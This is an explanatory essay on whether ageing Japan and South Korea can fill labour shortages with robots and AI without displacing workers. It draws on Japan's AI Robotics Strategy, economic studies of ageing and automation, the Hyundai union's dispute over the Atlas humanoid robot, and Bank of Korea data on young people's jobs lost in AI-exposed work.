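# Robots and AI in place of missing workers: can shrinking societies hand humanity's roles to machines without displacing anyone?

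## Why are Japan and South Korea turning to robots and AI?

Japan and South Korea are rich industrial countries with low birth rates, ageing populations and too few workers in a growing number of trades. Governments and firms in both countries see machines as part of the answer. They have long used industrial robots in factories, and they now want artificial intelligence (AI) in warehouses, care homes and public offices. Supporters regard this as a gentle kind of automation. Fortune (2026), for instance, described robots in Japan as not taking people's jobs but "filling the ones no one wants".

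Even if machines only take work that nobody is left to do, people might eventually hold few of the roles through which they once earned a living and had a say in how things were run. Each step would look harmless. For example, if a lorry driver retires and nobody applies for the route, a self-driving lorry can take it over without anyone losing a job.

Substitution means a machine doing work that a person did or would have done, whether or not anyone loses a job. Displacement is substitution that removes a person from a role they hold or would otherwise have obtained. The lorry on the retired driver's route is a substitute, but it displaces someone only if a younger driver would otherwise have got the route. Succession means AI lastingly taking over the economic and social roles that humans have held, whether by force or through a slow handover. Succession without displacement is therefore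 at least conceivable, and countries running short of people are a sensible place to look for early signs of it.

### Fewer births, fewer workers

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population steady without migration. Japan's is a little above one and South Korea's is below one.

In *AIの利活用を含む自治体DXについて*, 石川 (2026), an official of Japan's interior ministry, set out the consequences of population decline for local governments. Births in Japan fell from about 2.1 million in 1973 to about 730,000 in 2023, and they are falling faster than the official forecasters had assumed. Those forecasters expect the population to drop from 126.15 million in 2020 to about 104.7 million in 2050. The working-age population, meaning people aged 15 to 64, would fall from some 75 million to about 55 million, a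 decline nearly as large as that of the whole population. Its share of the population would fall by about seven percentage points, to 52.9%.

Higher birth rates could not fix the worker shortage soon. A child born in Japan in 2026 enters the working-age population in 2041 and probably starts a job some years later. For the next fifteen years, the options are to raise output per worker, draw more older people and women into work, admit foreign workers, or do without some services.

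South Korea is on course to become older than Japan. Bank of America projects that nearly 40% of South Koreans will be 65 or older by 2050, against about 37% of Japanese, 23% of Americans and 15% of Indians, according to The Korea Times' *Can AI save aging East Asian economies?* The same article reports that the Bank of Korea, the central bank, estimated in February 2025 that a shrinking workforce could cut the country's gross domestic product by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050, and that wide use of AI could limit the loss to 5.9% in the best case.

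That estimate helps explain the enthusiasm, since AI would offset almost two thirds of the damage. But it is a best case and covers only output. Eugene Lee, an economist at the investment group CLSA, told The Korea Times that AI can offset only some of the drag, because fewer households also buy less while governments owe more in pensions and health care. A robot can replace a missing welder on the production line, but it does not rent a flat or shop for groceries, and it pays no pension contributions unless a government designs a tax for that purpose.

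### Where the robots already are

Automation is usually measured by robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea has the highest density in the world, at about 1,012, according to 2024 data from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, cited by The Korea Times. China has 470, Japan has 419, and the world average is 162. South Korean factories therefore have roughly one robot for every ten employees, and Japanese factories have one for every 24.

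This measure has two limitations. It is a ratio, so it rises when a country's factory workforce shrinks, even if the country buys no new robots. It also covers only manufacturing, so it excludes delivery robots in hospitals and programs that draft letters in town halls. The trades with the worst shortages are often outside manufacturing. In Japanese road haulage and warehousing, 52 firms went bankrupt in 2025 because they lacked staff, the second-highest figure of any industry.

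Japan and South Korea have the means to automate as well as the need. Analysts at Bank of America said East Asia's chip, electronics and machinery industries make robots quicker and cheaper to deploy there than elsewhere. Louis Kuijs, chief Asia-Pacific economist at S&P Global Ratings, said the governments of China, South Korea and Singapore were the most active in spreading AI and robotics through the economy. He expected Japan to speed up because its workforce is shrinking and it is growing more reluctant to take in foreign workers.

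In South Korea, the largest sums are going into data centres and chipmaking. *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots*, an AFP dispatch in The Star, mentions record public and private investments there, worth hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Not all of this spending is a response to ageing. Chips are a major Korean export, and the country would have reason to invest in them even if women had two children on average. The link between demography and machines is easier to examine in Japan, where ministries have written it into a numerical plan.

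### Japan's plans

Older industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has taught them. They are fast and exact, but changing the product or shelf layout requires new programming, fixtures and spending, which has kept them largely inside big factories. Physical AI, which is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines, is meant to make robots easier to adapt. In lecture slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office (2026) described this as a move from having robots memorise actions to having them understand the world.

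Developers train a single model on images, language and recorded movements. The model receives a camera view and an instruction, and outputs a movement for the robot. Data on how real objects behave are hard to gather in bulk, so developers also train the model in simulation, for which the American chip company Nvidia offers a platform called Cosmos. Simulations still differ from real surroundings, and engineers have to close that gap before a robot is fit for a workplace.

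Japan's main government document is the Cabinet Secretariat's *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), the AI Robotics Strategy. Ministries agreed on it in March 2026 and amended it on 27 May, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) released the revised version on 30 June. The ministries hope to keep the economy growing and essential services running while the population falls. By 2040, they want Japan to have about 10 million AI robots at work and Japanese firms to hold more than 30% of the world market for multi-purpose robots, or about 20 trillion yen out of an expected 60 trillion.

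In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), industry minister Ryosei Akazawa confirmed the target of 10 million and said it now covers 18 fields, the newest being restaurants, food manufacturing and health care. The others include small-batch manufacturing, shipbuilding, logistics, construction, retail, elderly care, farming, waste disposal, policing and defence.

Japanese planners think robot makers won't invest in mass production without buyers, and that buyers stay away because small production runs keep prices high. They want the state to break this deadlock, so the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, a one-page policy package, pairs subsidies for makers with support for users. Public bodies are to buy robots regularly for disaster response, construction, defence and research. Every robot in service would also provide data for training the next models,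 which should make later robots better and cheaper.

Japan wants its own software for these machines. On 30 June Akazawa announced that Noetra Corp. and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body, would lead development of a domestic multimodal foundation model. This is a large general model, trained on several kinds of data such as text, images and sound, that others can adapt to particular robots and tasks. SoftBank and Sony are among the firms behind Noetra, according to The Star, and press reports say public funding could reach US$6.1 billion over five years, depending on results. Akazawa argued that Japan's advantage lies in data from its own workplaces, citing elderly care, factories and the decommissioning of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

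Japan's programme goes beyond robots. The cabinet adopted the country's first national AI plan in December 2025, and six months later officials circulated a draft for the second phase, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). The draft lists population decline among Japan's long-standing problems, alongside weak domestic investment and stagnant wages, and aims to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. It emphasises physical AI and "vertical AI", which developers build for a single trade using that trade's records and know-how. The government has already given 180,000 of its employees access to generative AI, and the draft calls for local governments that are short of resources to adopt AI too.

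Japan's programme covers more than machines for the heavy work that young people avoid. Much of the draft concerns AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps on their own. It describes AI as becoming "an entity capable of undertaking decision-making and execution for organizations and society". The draft also includes a promise to confront the effects on employment and to examine what people should contribute in such a society, including responsibility for judgement.

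### How solid is the figure of 10 million?

The target of 10 million robots is newer than the strategy. The Cabinet Secretariat's March summary, *AIロボティクス戦略*, lists the 20 trillion yen market among its goals but no number of robots. METI's *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026), slides dated 30 April, also includes the market goal without a number of robots, and lists 16 fields. By 27 May there were 18 fields, and the 10 million target had been added.

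The ministries are mainly counting multi-purpose robots. These are machines that move about by themselves on two legs, four legs or wheels, and autonomous machines that both move and handle objects. Conventional robots that do one job, such as a welding arm on a car line, are not the main focus. The strategy does not directly cover self-driving vehicles and drones, because their markets and rules differ too much. The target is more demanding than it sounds, because Japan cannot reach it by relabelling the robots its factories already own.

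Targets for single fields stand in the Cabinet Secretariat's *各分野別のＡＩロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026), a set of roadmaps attached to the strategy:

| Field | Robots in 2030 | Robots in 2040 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-batch manufacturing | 160,000 | 2.21 million | about 30% |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1.6 million | about 35% |

Together these two fields supply 3.8 million of the 10 million. To meet the targets, Japan would have to sustain the growth rates in the last column for ten years. According to a note in the roadmaps, the targets assume full use of all necessary policy resources, so they are estimates of what could happen if the necessary money and rules are in place. The total also covers 18 fields, including food and medicine, whose roadmaps did not yet exist on 27 May.

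The planners acknowledge that wheeled robots work well on level floors in simple surroundings but have trouble planning a route outdoors, and that legged robots still struggle to walk steadily. Robots that run on AI so far handle only simple tasks, slowly and imprecisely. Until about 2030 the ministries therefore want to concentrate on patrolling and moving things, through eight kinds of task that recur across many industries: inspection and transport (each indoors and outdoors), cleaning, loading and palletising, handling goods, and welding, painting and machining as a single group. What the roadmaps call finger work, such as pinching, kneading or fitting parts together, comes later. Safety rules will also need attention, because Japanese law requires fences or similar protection around industrial robots of more than 80 watts that could endanger workers, and the planned robots are meant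 to move among workers.

Japan's government had already issued a New Robot Strategy in 2015 and a further plan in 2019. The Cabinet Secretariat credits them with better cooperation between firms, universities and the state, and with some useful trials, but concedes that robots did not spread as far as planners had hoped. Too few companies could design, install and maintain robot systems in trades that are hard to automate, and demand stayed too small to support steady production. The public research funder NEDO had reached a similar conclusion in its *ロボット分野における研究開発と社会実装の大局的なアクションプラン* (2023), which found that after more than 30 joint public-private projects, a gap remained between what robots offered and what workplaces needed. Unlike the earlier plans, the new strategy works on demand and supply at once. This is a reasonable response to those problems, but there is no evidence yet that it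 will produce growth of 30% a year.

Japan's working-age population will shrink by nearly 15 million over two decades, according to Fortune. The 10 million robots can't simply be subtracted from that number, because robots differ in how much work they do. A cart that carries trays in a hospital does a small part of one person's job, while a warehouse robot that runs day and night may do more than one. A fall in the working-age population is also not the same as a labour shortage of that size, because a smaller country needs fewer shops, lorries and houses. For scale, ten million robots would come to about one for every five or six working-age people forecast for 2050.

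Robots also need people to program and maintain them, and the roadmaps already record a lack of such workers in small factories. In May 2025, METI projected that Japan would need 4.98 million workers with AI and robotics skills by 2040 but would have 1.72 million, as reported in China Daily's *Japan projects shortage of 3.26m workers in AI, robotics by 2040* (2025). This shortage may limit the plan more than the machines themselves do, and the workers to fill it must come from the same shrinking generations.

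Labour shortage is only one motive. The strategy's first goal is international competitiveness, and the figures in METI's *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026) show why. In 2022 Japanese firms had 65.9% of the world market for industrial robots but only 11.7% of the market for service robots, which was more than three times as large. The forecast of a 60 trillion yen market comes from the consultancy McKinsey. The Cabinet Office's July slides listed nine prominent humanoid robots, of which five were American, three Chinese and one Norwegian.

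These commercial aims suggest that machines may do more than fill gaps. The ministries chose their fields by market size, demand for robots, the maturity of the technology and how easily workplaces could adopt robots. None of these criteria depends on whether a particular job is vacant. The planners expect robots to spread from the 18 fields to others, including housework, and over the longer term to supplement and increasingly replace human labour.

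## Does a shortage of workers cause automation?

Japan's ministries want robots because the country lacks workers and because the market for robots is worth winning. One government's plans can't show how much each reason matters, so economists have compared countries that are ageing at different speeds to see whether the faster-ageing ones automate more and whether ageing is the cause.

These comparisons rest on the theory of directed technical change. Inventors work on what they expect to be profitable, so when one input becomes scarce and expensive, they develop equipment that needs less of it. The International Monetary Fund working paper *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026) traces the idea to the historian H. J. Habakkuk, who in 1962 linked high wages in nineteenth-century America to faster mechanisation there than in Britain. The main application to ageing is *Demographics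 and Automation*, by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021).

### From an older workforce to more machines

Acemoglu and Restrepo divide workers into "middle-aged" (21 to 55, which includes the young) and "older" (56 and above). In their model, middle-aged workers do production tasks such as welding and assembly, which take strength and dexterity, while older workers do support tasks. The division is less strict in real workplaces, but American census data do show people moving out of blue-collar jobs from about age 50 or 55.

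As a population ages, there are fewer middle-aged workers for each older one. Employers compete for them and their wage rises, while the wage of older workers falls. A firm then hands a production task to a machine if a suitable machine exists and

W / A > P

where W is the hourly wage, A is the number of units a worker produces in an hour, and P is the machine's cost per unit. The left side is therefore the wage cost of one unit.

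Suppose, with invented numbers, that a welder earns 2,000 yen an hour and makes 10 welds in that time, so each weld costs 200 yen in wages. A robot would cost 240 yen per weld, so the firm keeps the welder. If population ageing raises the wage to 2,600 yen, the welder's cost per weld rises to 260 yen and the robot becomes cheaper. Fitting cables is harder for machines. If a worker fits 10 cables an hour and a robot costs 400 yen per cable, the firm will keep using people for that job until the wage passes 4,000 yen.

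Higher wages also encourage companies to invent new machines. A machine maker earns more when its product saves customers more money, and replacing a worker saves more when wages are higher. That makes it more profitable to develop machines for tasks that machines could not do before, such as the cables. Acemoglu and Restrepo predict the strongest response in industries that rely heavily on middle-aged workers and in those whose tasks are easiest to automate.

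Automation can partly limit itself. When one industry automates, demand for production workers falls, which holds down their wages and gives other industries less reason to automate. But if the new machines raise productivity enough, they can push wages up and encourage more automation.

In this model no job stays empty, because wages rise until employers have all the workers they are willing to pay for. Real vacancies, however, can last for months. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026), in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, point to the old explanation that a firm can't easily offer newcomers more without also raising the pay of its existing staff. If the welding firm has nine welders at 2,000 yen an hour and must pay everyone 2,050 yen to attract a tenth, its wage bill rises by 2,500 yen an hour for ten extra welds, or 250 yen each. The robot is already cheaper than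 that. A machine can therefore be the better way to fill a vacancy even when wages have hardly moved, which may help explain why Japanese officials complain of both stagnant pay and missing workers.

### What the country comparisons found

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested their predictions on 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55, from 1990 to the United Nations projection for 2025. They included future ageing because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a buyer has reason to consider how many workers will be available later. They measured automation as the growth in industrial robots per thousand industrial workers, with the number of workers fixed at its 1990 level. Unlike ordinary robot density, this measure can't rise just because the workforce shrinks.

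Countries that aged faster added more robots. An extra ten percentage points in the age ratio went with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about three over the period. Differences in ageing could account for about half of the gap in robot adoption between Germany and the United States. MIT News' *Study*, an article from Acemoglu's university, put the share at 80%, based on a version of the analysis that gives more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors.

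Differences in how fast countries were ageing statistically explained, on their own, 35% of the variation in how quickly they added robots. This figure is not the share of the world's robots that ageing produced, and it leaves out anything that affected every country equally, such as a worldwide fall in robot prices.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a working-paper version, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) counted people as middle-aged from 26 rather than 21, and found only 0.9 extra robots for the same ten-point rise. The different age limit may not be the only reason for the lower figure, but the estimate evidently depends on choices like this.

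Japan is missing from the 60 countries because the industry federation that supplies the data changed its definition of a Japanese industrial robot in 2000, so the earlier and later figures aren't comparable. South Korea aged fastest and added the most robots, but the link between aging and robot adoption remained in checks designed to limit its influence on the result.

Causation could also run the other way. If robots change wages and job prospects, they may affect who moves into or out of a country, and so how old its population becomes. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used birth rates from 1950 to 1984 as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in ageing that later robot adoption could not have influenced. They then estimated the effect using only the part of ageing that these birth rates predict, and got almost the same result as in the simple comparison. This method assumes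 that past birth rates affect robot adoption only through the age of the population.

Timing also supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's account. Current and expected ageing predicted robot purchases after 1993, but ageing between 1950 and 1990 did not. Abeliansky and Prettner had tied automation to slower population growth in 2017, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found that population decline made no difference once they accounted for the balance between older and younger adults, which did matter. On this evidence, a town that loses workers of all ages evenly would have no special reason to buy robots. Japanese debate tends to treat ageing and shrinking as a single problem, but they had different effects in this research.

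### Evidence from American regions and from patents

Within the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that roughly form local labour markets. They had no count of robots for each zone, so they recorded whether it had any robot integrators, firms that install, program and maintain industrial robots. A ten-point rise in the age ratio between 1990 and 2015 raised the chance of having an integrator by 6.45 percentage points, against an average chance of 20%.

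This result depends heavily on the instrument. Without it, the estimate falls to about 1.5 points and is hard to tell from zero, possibly because thriving industrial areas attract both young workers and robot firms, which would hide the effect of ageing. There is good reason to use the instrument here, since Americans move between regions far more than people move between countries. Still, I would put less weight on the regional result than on the international one.

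Patents offer a test of the claim about inventors. Across 69 countries, an extra 20 points of ageing, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, was associated with a 24% rise in robotics patents relative to other patents. The full-sample estimate becomes too imprecise to rely on when the analysis also controls for the size of each country's manufacturing sector and its total number of patents. In trade data, which include Japan, the same difference in ageing was associated with roughly twice the robot exports relative to other exports of intermediate goods.

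Ageing countries imported more automatic welding machines and numerically controlled tools, but not more computers, hand-operated machine tools or vending machines. Their inventors did not similarly favour software, nanotechnology or drugs. A general love of technology, or older customers wanting more gadgets, would not easily explain this pattern.

### Does the economy come out ahead?

Robots may soften the economic cost of ageing, but the model can't say whether they cancel it. When an older worker takes the place of a middle-aged one, output per worker moves in the direction of

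V − W + P × (change in machines)

where V is the older worker's wage. Earnings usually peak when people are in their forties, so V is normally below W and the first part of the sum is negative. The extra machines work in the other direction.

Suppose, for illustration, that a middle-aged worker produces output worth 100 and an older worker produces output worth 80. If ageing also brings in machine services worth 12, the economy loses 8. If it brings in services worth 25, the economy gains 5. The result depends on how many tasks machines can take over at a reasonable price.

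Acemoglu and Restrepo studied industries in 24 countries between 1995 and 2007 and found no clear overall effect of ageing on value added per worker. A ten-point rise in their measure of ageing was associated with a 1.9% fall, but the margin of error was large enough to include a gain. The differences between industries were clearer. Value added per worker rose about 16% in industries with the most tasks suited to robots, relative to those with the fewest. Makers of cars, electronics, machinery, and chemicals, including plastics and medicines, are likely to gain. Workers' share of income also tended to fall more in industries suited to robots, so wages did not keep pace with the extra output.

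These are not the trades where Japan's shortages do the most harm. A lack of care workers will raise wages or lengthen waiting lists, but employers can adopt robots only once somebody has built one that can do the work. Scarcity gives inventors a reason to try, but nothing in the model guarantees that they will succeed.

### Other possible causes

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the same industries across 58 countries and found that the faster-ageing countries installed more robots. The link between ageing and robots therefore isn't explained only by which industries a country has, although Germany and South Korea do make many cars, and car factories use many robots. As predicted, the effect was larger in industries that rely on middle-aged workers. Ten points of ageing added about 0.25 robots per thousand workers each year in chemicals, plastics and medicines, which rely on these workers,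 but only 0.05 in textiles.

High wages are more a part of how ageing leads to automation than a competing explanation, although a country can have them for reasons unrelated to age. The link between ageing and robot use held after the analysis controlled for national income and schooling at the start of the period, and for union bargaining, job protection and taxes on labour. These last three were themselves associated with more robots, presumably because they make workers more expensive.

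Industrial policy is harder to rule out because the main analysis doesn't measure it separately. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 1993–2005 with 2005–2014 within each country, which removes the influence of steady, long-standing support for robot makers. The link between ageing and robot adoption remained, but the estimates were less precise, and the published table prints identical figures for two different statistical methods, which is a reason to be cautious about this check. The comparison also can't remove the influence of support that grows because a country is ageing, such as Japan's current robot strategy. Ageing would still be a cause in such cases, but it would act through government policy as well as through wages, so its effect could change if the policy did.

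Nguyen raises another possibility, that older populations may save more, which would make borrowing cheaper and machines more affordable even if wages stayed the same. But cheaper borrowing should encourage firms to buy more equipment of every kind, and the trade data show no such general increase.

If women are less likely than men to do factory work, then more women in the workforce should make production workers relatively scarcer and lead to more robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no consistent sign of this effect and called its absence a puzzle. More schooling also draws people away from factory work, and in rich countries it was associated with more robots. I think the evidence as a whole makes a strong case that ageing has encouraged factory automation, but a weaker case for any precise estimate of how much.

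### From factory robots to office AI

The most direct recent test uses firms instead of countries. Nguyen examined World Bank surveys of 89,380 firms in 144 countries from 2022 to 2025. A language model read the firms' own descriptions of changes in how they worked and identified 1,656 that had adopted AI, robots or other automation. Nguyen then compared adoption with the number of people aged 65 or over per 100 people of working age.

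Ten more older people per 100 raised the chance that a firm had automated by about 0.6 percentage points, a sizeable increase given that only 1.9% of all firms had done so. An instrumental-variable estimate based on each country's age structure in 2000 supported the result. As in the earlier research, the size of the working-age population mattered less than its age, and slower growth in that population did not predict more automation.

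The effect was strongest among large firms and appeared in manufacturing but not clearly in services. It was no longer distinguishable from zero when Nguyen weighted the firms to match each country's mix of businesses, which made small firms count for more. Only 221 firms mentioned AI explicitly, and these were more often in services. For them, the link with ageing was borderline once the analysis included all the controls.

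Acemoglu and Restrepo's model also gives a reason for caution. In it, ageing increases the supply of support workers, which makes their work cheaper and gives firms less reason to automate offices. The model leaves out retirement, though. In a country like Japan, where the entire working-age population is shrinking, clerks and engineers can become scarce too.

Carioli and colleagues found some evidence that a shortage of workers leads firms to adopt AI. They counted the vacancies that 2,973 German firms had failed to fill as planned in 2017, including those filled late or with someone less qualified than the firm wanted. About 37% of the firms had at least one. Firms with more of these vacancies were more likely to start using AI afterwards, and used it in more ways. The link was especially clear for jobs that needed a degree or skills in science and technology.

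Growing firms may both struggle to recruit and be keen on new technology, so the researchers also used two local conditions as instruments: vacancies in the same district and sector, and the number of workers at firms that had gone bankrupt there. The vacancy instrument isn't fully convincing, since a booming local industry could have many vacancies and also adopt AI quickly. The main sample contained just 86 AI users and predates the chatbots and writing tools that offices use now.

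Price may matter more than any of this. An industrial robot often costs nearly as much per unit of output as a worker, so a modest change in wages can determine which one a firm chooses. Software can be far cheaper than a worker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a routine letter costs 500 yen of a clerk's time or 50 yen with an AI system, including the time to check it. The firm would choose the AI system even if clerks were plentiful and their wages fell by half. A shortage might lead the firm to buy the system sooner, but the firm would still keep it after the shortage ended.

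Surveys of executives suggest that firms have other motives too. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that AI's productivity gains came mainly from innovation and from changes linked to demand. Most of the firms still made only shallow use of AI. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4% without reducing their employment in the short run. Neither result depends on a shortage of workers, and the larger companies in the executive survey expected to cut routine clerical jobs that people now hold.

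## Do machines take empty posts or occupied ones?

Some firms plan to cut clerical jobs that people now hold, contrary to the claim, also made by The Indian Express, that robots in Japan only fill jobs nobody wants. In *No one's raising their hand*, Gioino (2026) quotes Ally Warson, a partner at the venture capital firm UP.Partners, as saying that no one will sign up for some 600,000 unfilled industrial jobs. Warson's firm invests in construction robots, and the article doesn't specify which country her figure refers to.

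A 2024 survey by Reuters and Nikkei found that a lack of workers was the main reason Japanese firms were turning to automation and AI. But when employers report a shortage, they mean that they can't find enough workers at the pay and conditions they offer.

### A vacancy has a price

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a haulage firm advertises a night route at 1,300 yen an hour and nobody applies. Three qualified drivers would take it at 1,700 yen. A self-driving lorry would do the work for the equivalent of 1,500 yen.

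Whether the lorry displaces anyone depends on how much the route earns. If it earns enough to cover 2,000 yen an hour, a firm without the lorry would probably raise its offer in the end and hire one of the three drivers, so the lorry takes a person's job. If the route covers only 1,600 yen, the firm would have dropped it, so the lorry keeps a service running without taking a driver's job. In both cases, the firm can truthfully say that it advertised the job and nobody took it.

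Posts can go unfilled because of bad conditions as well as low pay. *Robots Bring Profit — and Unease — to South Korea's Shaky Labour Market*, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, reports that more South Koreans now avoid "3D jobs" (difficult, dirty and dangerous ones) and that factories increasingly rely on foreign trainees and seasonal workers. The Foundation also found that Korean companies were coming to prefer robots because robots work around the clock, don't complain and reduce the bargaining power of strong unions. Those reasons would apply even if the companies had enough applicants.

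Some employers can't easily raise pay. In Japanese elderly care, the state sets the fees that providers receive under public insurance, so a care home that paid far more than its neighbours would have to find the money elsewhere. Posts there may stay empty even though some people would take them at a higher wage. The government and the people who pay premiums and taxes partly decide that wage.

Shortage forecasts usually leave out the effect of higher pay on the supply of workers. Recruit Works Institute (2023), a Japanese research body, projected that by 2040 Japan would lack 24.2% of the drivers it needs, 25.3% of the care workers and 22.0% of the construction workers, with a gap of 11 million people across all jobs. These percentages compare projected demand for labour with projected supply. They don't show how many more people would drive lorries or look after the old if the work paid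 better.

Wages offer a partial check, since employers desperate for staff should be bidding them up. METI's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026), a projection of employment in 2040, has real wages rising by 1.3% a year if investment is strong and by 0.6% if it is not. Japan's spring pay talks in 2024 produced rises of 5.1%, but wages across the economy grew by only 2.8% before inflation. These figures don't suggest that employers in general are competing hard for workers, although a national average could hide steeper rises in trades such as driving.

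### Robots and jobs in Japanese industry

Employment rose where robots arrived in Japanese industry, according to *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022; published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2024), which covers the country's robots and workers from 1978 to 2017. If robots only filled gaps, employment should have held steady.

A booming industry buys more robots and hires more people at the same time, so simply counting robots and workers in each industry would be misleading. The researchers used robot prices instead. They calculated the average price of a robot for each application, such as welding or assembly, from Japan Robot Association records. Industries used very different mixes of robots. In 1982, makers of cars and other transport equipment spent 46% of their robot budgets on welding robots and 7% on assembly robots, while electrical firms spent 3%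 on welding and 76% on assembly. Welding robots then became cheaper much faster than assembly robots, mostly because of technical advances, so the two industries faced different price falls for reasons that had little to do with how many people they wanted to employ.

Adachi and colleagues compared 13 industry groups at eight dates. A 1% fall in the price of an industry's robots led it to use 1.54% more robots and employ 0.44% more people. The employment effect stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% when they instead used the prices of exported robots, or prices calculated without that industry.

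Cheaper robots can create jobs because they also make the product cheaper. Leaving aside influences that all industries share, the model works out as

change in employment = task shift + (σ − ε) × change in unit cost

with every change in per cent. The task shift is the work that moves from people to robots, so it is negative. The letter σ measures how readily a producer swaps one task for another when their costs change, and ε measures how strongly sales respond to the price of the product.

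In an invented example, robots remove 8% of an industry's work and cut its unit costs by 10%, and σ is 0.5. If ε is 2, the second term is (0.5 − 2) × (−10), or +15, and employment grows by 7%. If customers are less sensitive to price and ε is only 1, the second term is +5 and employment falls by 3%. This is why we can learn little from car factories about a trade whose customers won't buy more when the price drops.

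A 1% fall in robot prices raised an industry's output by about 0.6%, and nearly all of the increase went to buyers in Japan. Product prices fell by about 0.26%, though this result appears only when the researchers exclude electrical machinery, whose price data are unreliable.

Adachi and colleagues compared local labour markets in Japan over periods of 15 years. One more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by about 1.9% and manufacturing employment by 5.9%. Hourly wages rose by 4%, while average working hours fell by about 2%. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparable estimate for the United States is a 1.7% fall in employment. Adachi and colleagues suggest that long-term contracts, pay by seniority and company-based unions made Japanese workers less likely to object to robots.

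Employment grew in the areas that gained robots, but population grew nearly as much, and the share of residents with a job did not clearly change. New factory jobs seem to have attracted people from other parts of Japan more than they put people without jobs to work. Comparisons between industries or regions also cannot establish what happened to employment in the country as a whole, since a growing industry may take customers and staff from others. An earlier study by Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019), which used different data, found a positive link between robots and manufacturing jobs but no clear link with total employment.

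Even so, robots took over welding and assembly in factories full of people, which contradicts the claim that they only take empty posts. Those industries still grew enough to employ more workers.

South Korea's record with robots is more mixed. A 2021 Bank of Korea report, cited by the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, found that one more industrial robot per 1,000 workers lowered employment by 0.1 percentage points and real wage growth by 0.3 points. Another Korean study from the same year found job losses in manufacturing and less skilled services, but no significant loss overall.

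### The dispute at Hyundai

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group unveiled the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot from its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Hyundai plans to use Atlas in its factories from 2028, beginning with an electric-car plant in the United States. Within weeks of the unveiling, Hyundai's Korean union warned of "employment shocks" in an internal letter and insisted that no such robot would enter a workplace without the union's agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) reports that the union described the robots as a way to cut labour costs. The union also claimed that one Atlas would replace three workers, according to the headline of Asia Business Daily's *One Atlas Replaces Three Workers... Absolutely No Introduction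 Without Agreement*, but this was a bargaining claim made two years before the planned deployment.

*Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reported that by June the union was preparing to use a strike to press for job guarantees. Its members struck for 60 hours over the summer, including their first full-day strike in a decade. The industry estimated the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal as attention turns*), while Hyundai estimated just over 1 trillion (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*). Workers were striking over bonuses as much as robots, so the lost sales don't measure how strongly they opposed Atlas.

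Members approved a settlement with 61.55% of the vote, according to Reuters' *Hyundai South Korean union approves wage deal after weeks of strikes* (2026). Both sides accepted that the company needs AI and robotics. Hyundai agreed to share its plans for new technology and to hold further talks on employment when it starts new businesses, but the reported terms don't include the veto the union had demanded.

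These are jobs people want. The union estimated that the deal would add 40.84 million won, or about US$29,000, to each member's pay in 2026. Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028, but the workforce will grow only if fewer people than that retire in the meantime. If 1,000 left and 500 joined, Hyundai would have 500 fewer workers without dismissing anyone. The loss would fall on applicants it never hired, who had no vote on the deal.

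### Young Koreans and office AI

People who never got a job are hard to count, but the Bank of Korea tried in October 2025. It matched pension records for each age group and industry with a measure of the industry's exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could do or assist with its work. Between July 2022 and July 2025, the number of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000. Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder... 200,000 Jobs Lost Over Three Years* reported that 208,000 of those losses were in work highly exposed to AI, such as computer programming. Employment of people in their fifties rose even in this highly exposed work.

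The Bank called this seniority-biased technological change. Junior employees often do routine work that can be written down as rules, such as sorting data or drafting standard documents, and AI can increasingly do this work. Senior employees rely more on experience and on dealing with people, and AI more often assists them. A firm can give the junior tasks to software and recruit fewer beginners.

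An August 2026 update extended the period to June 2026. Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) reported that young people lost 285,000 jobs, 94% of them in highly exposed industries, while people in their fifties gained 230,000. The share of young people among new hires fell from 36.9% in 2014–2019 to 29.3% in 2024–2026. Unemployment among young graduates of four-year universities reached 7.0%, compared with 5.4% for young people with less education, although the two rates had once been similar. Youth employment fell more in industries where AI automated more of the work than in those where it mainly assisted people.

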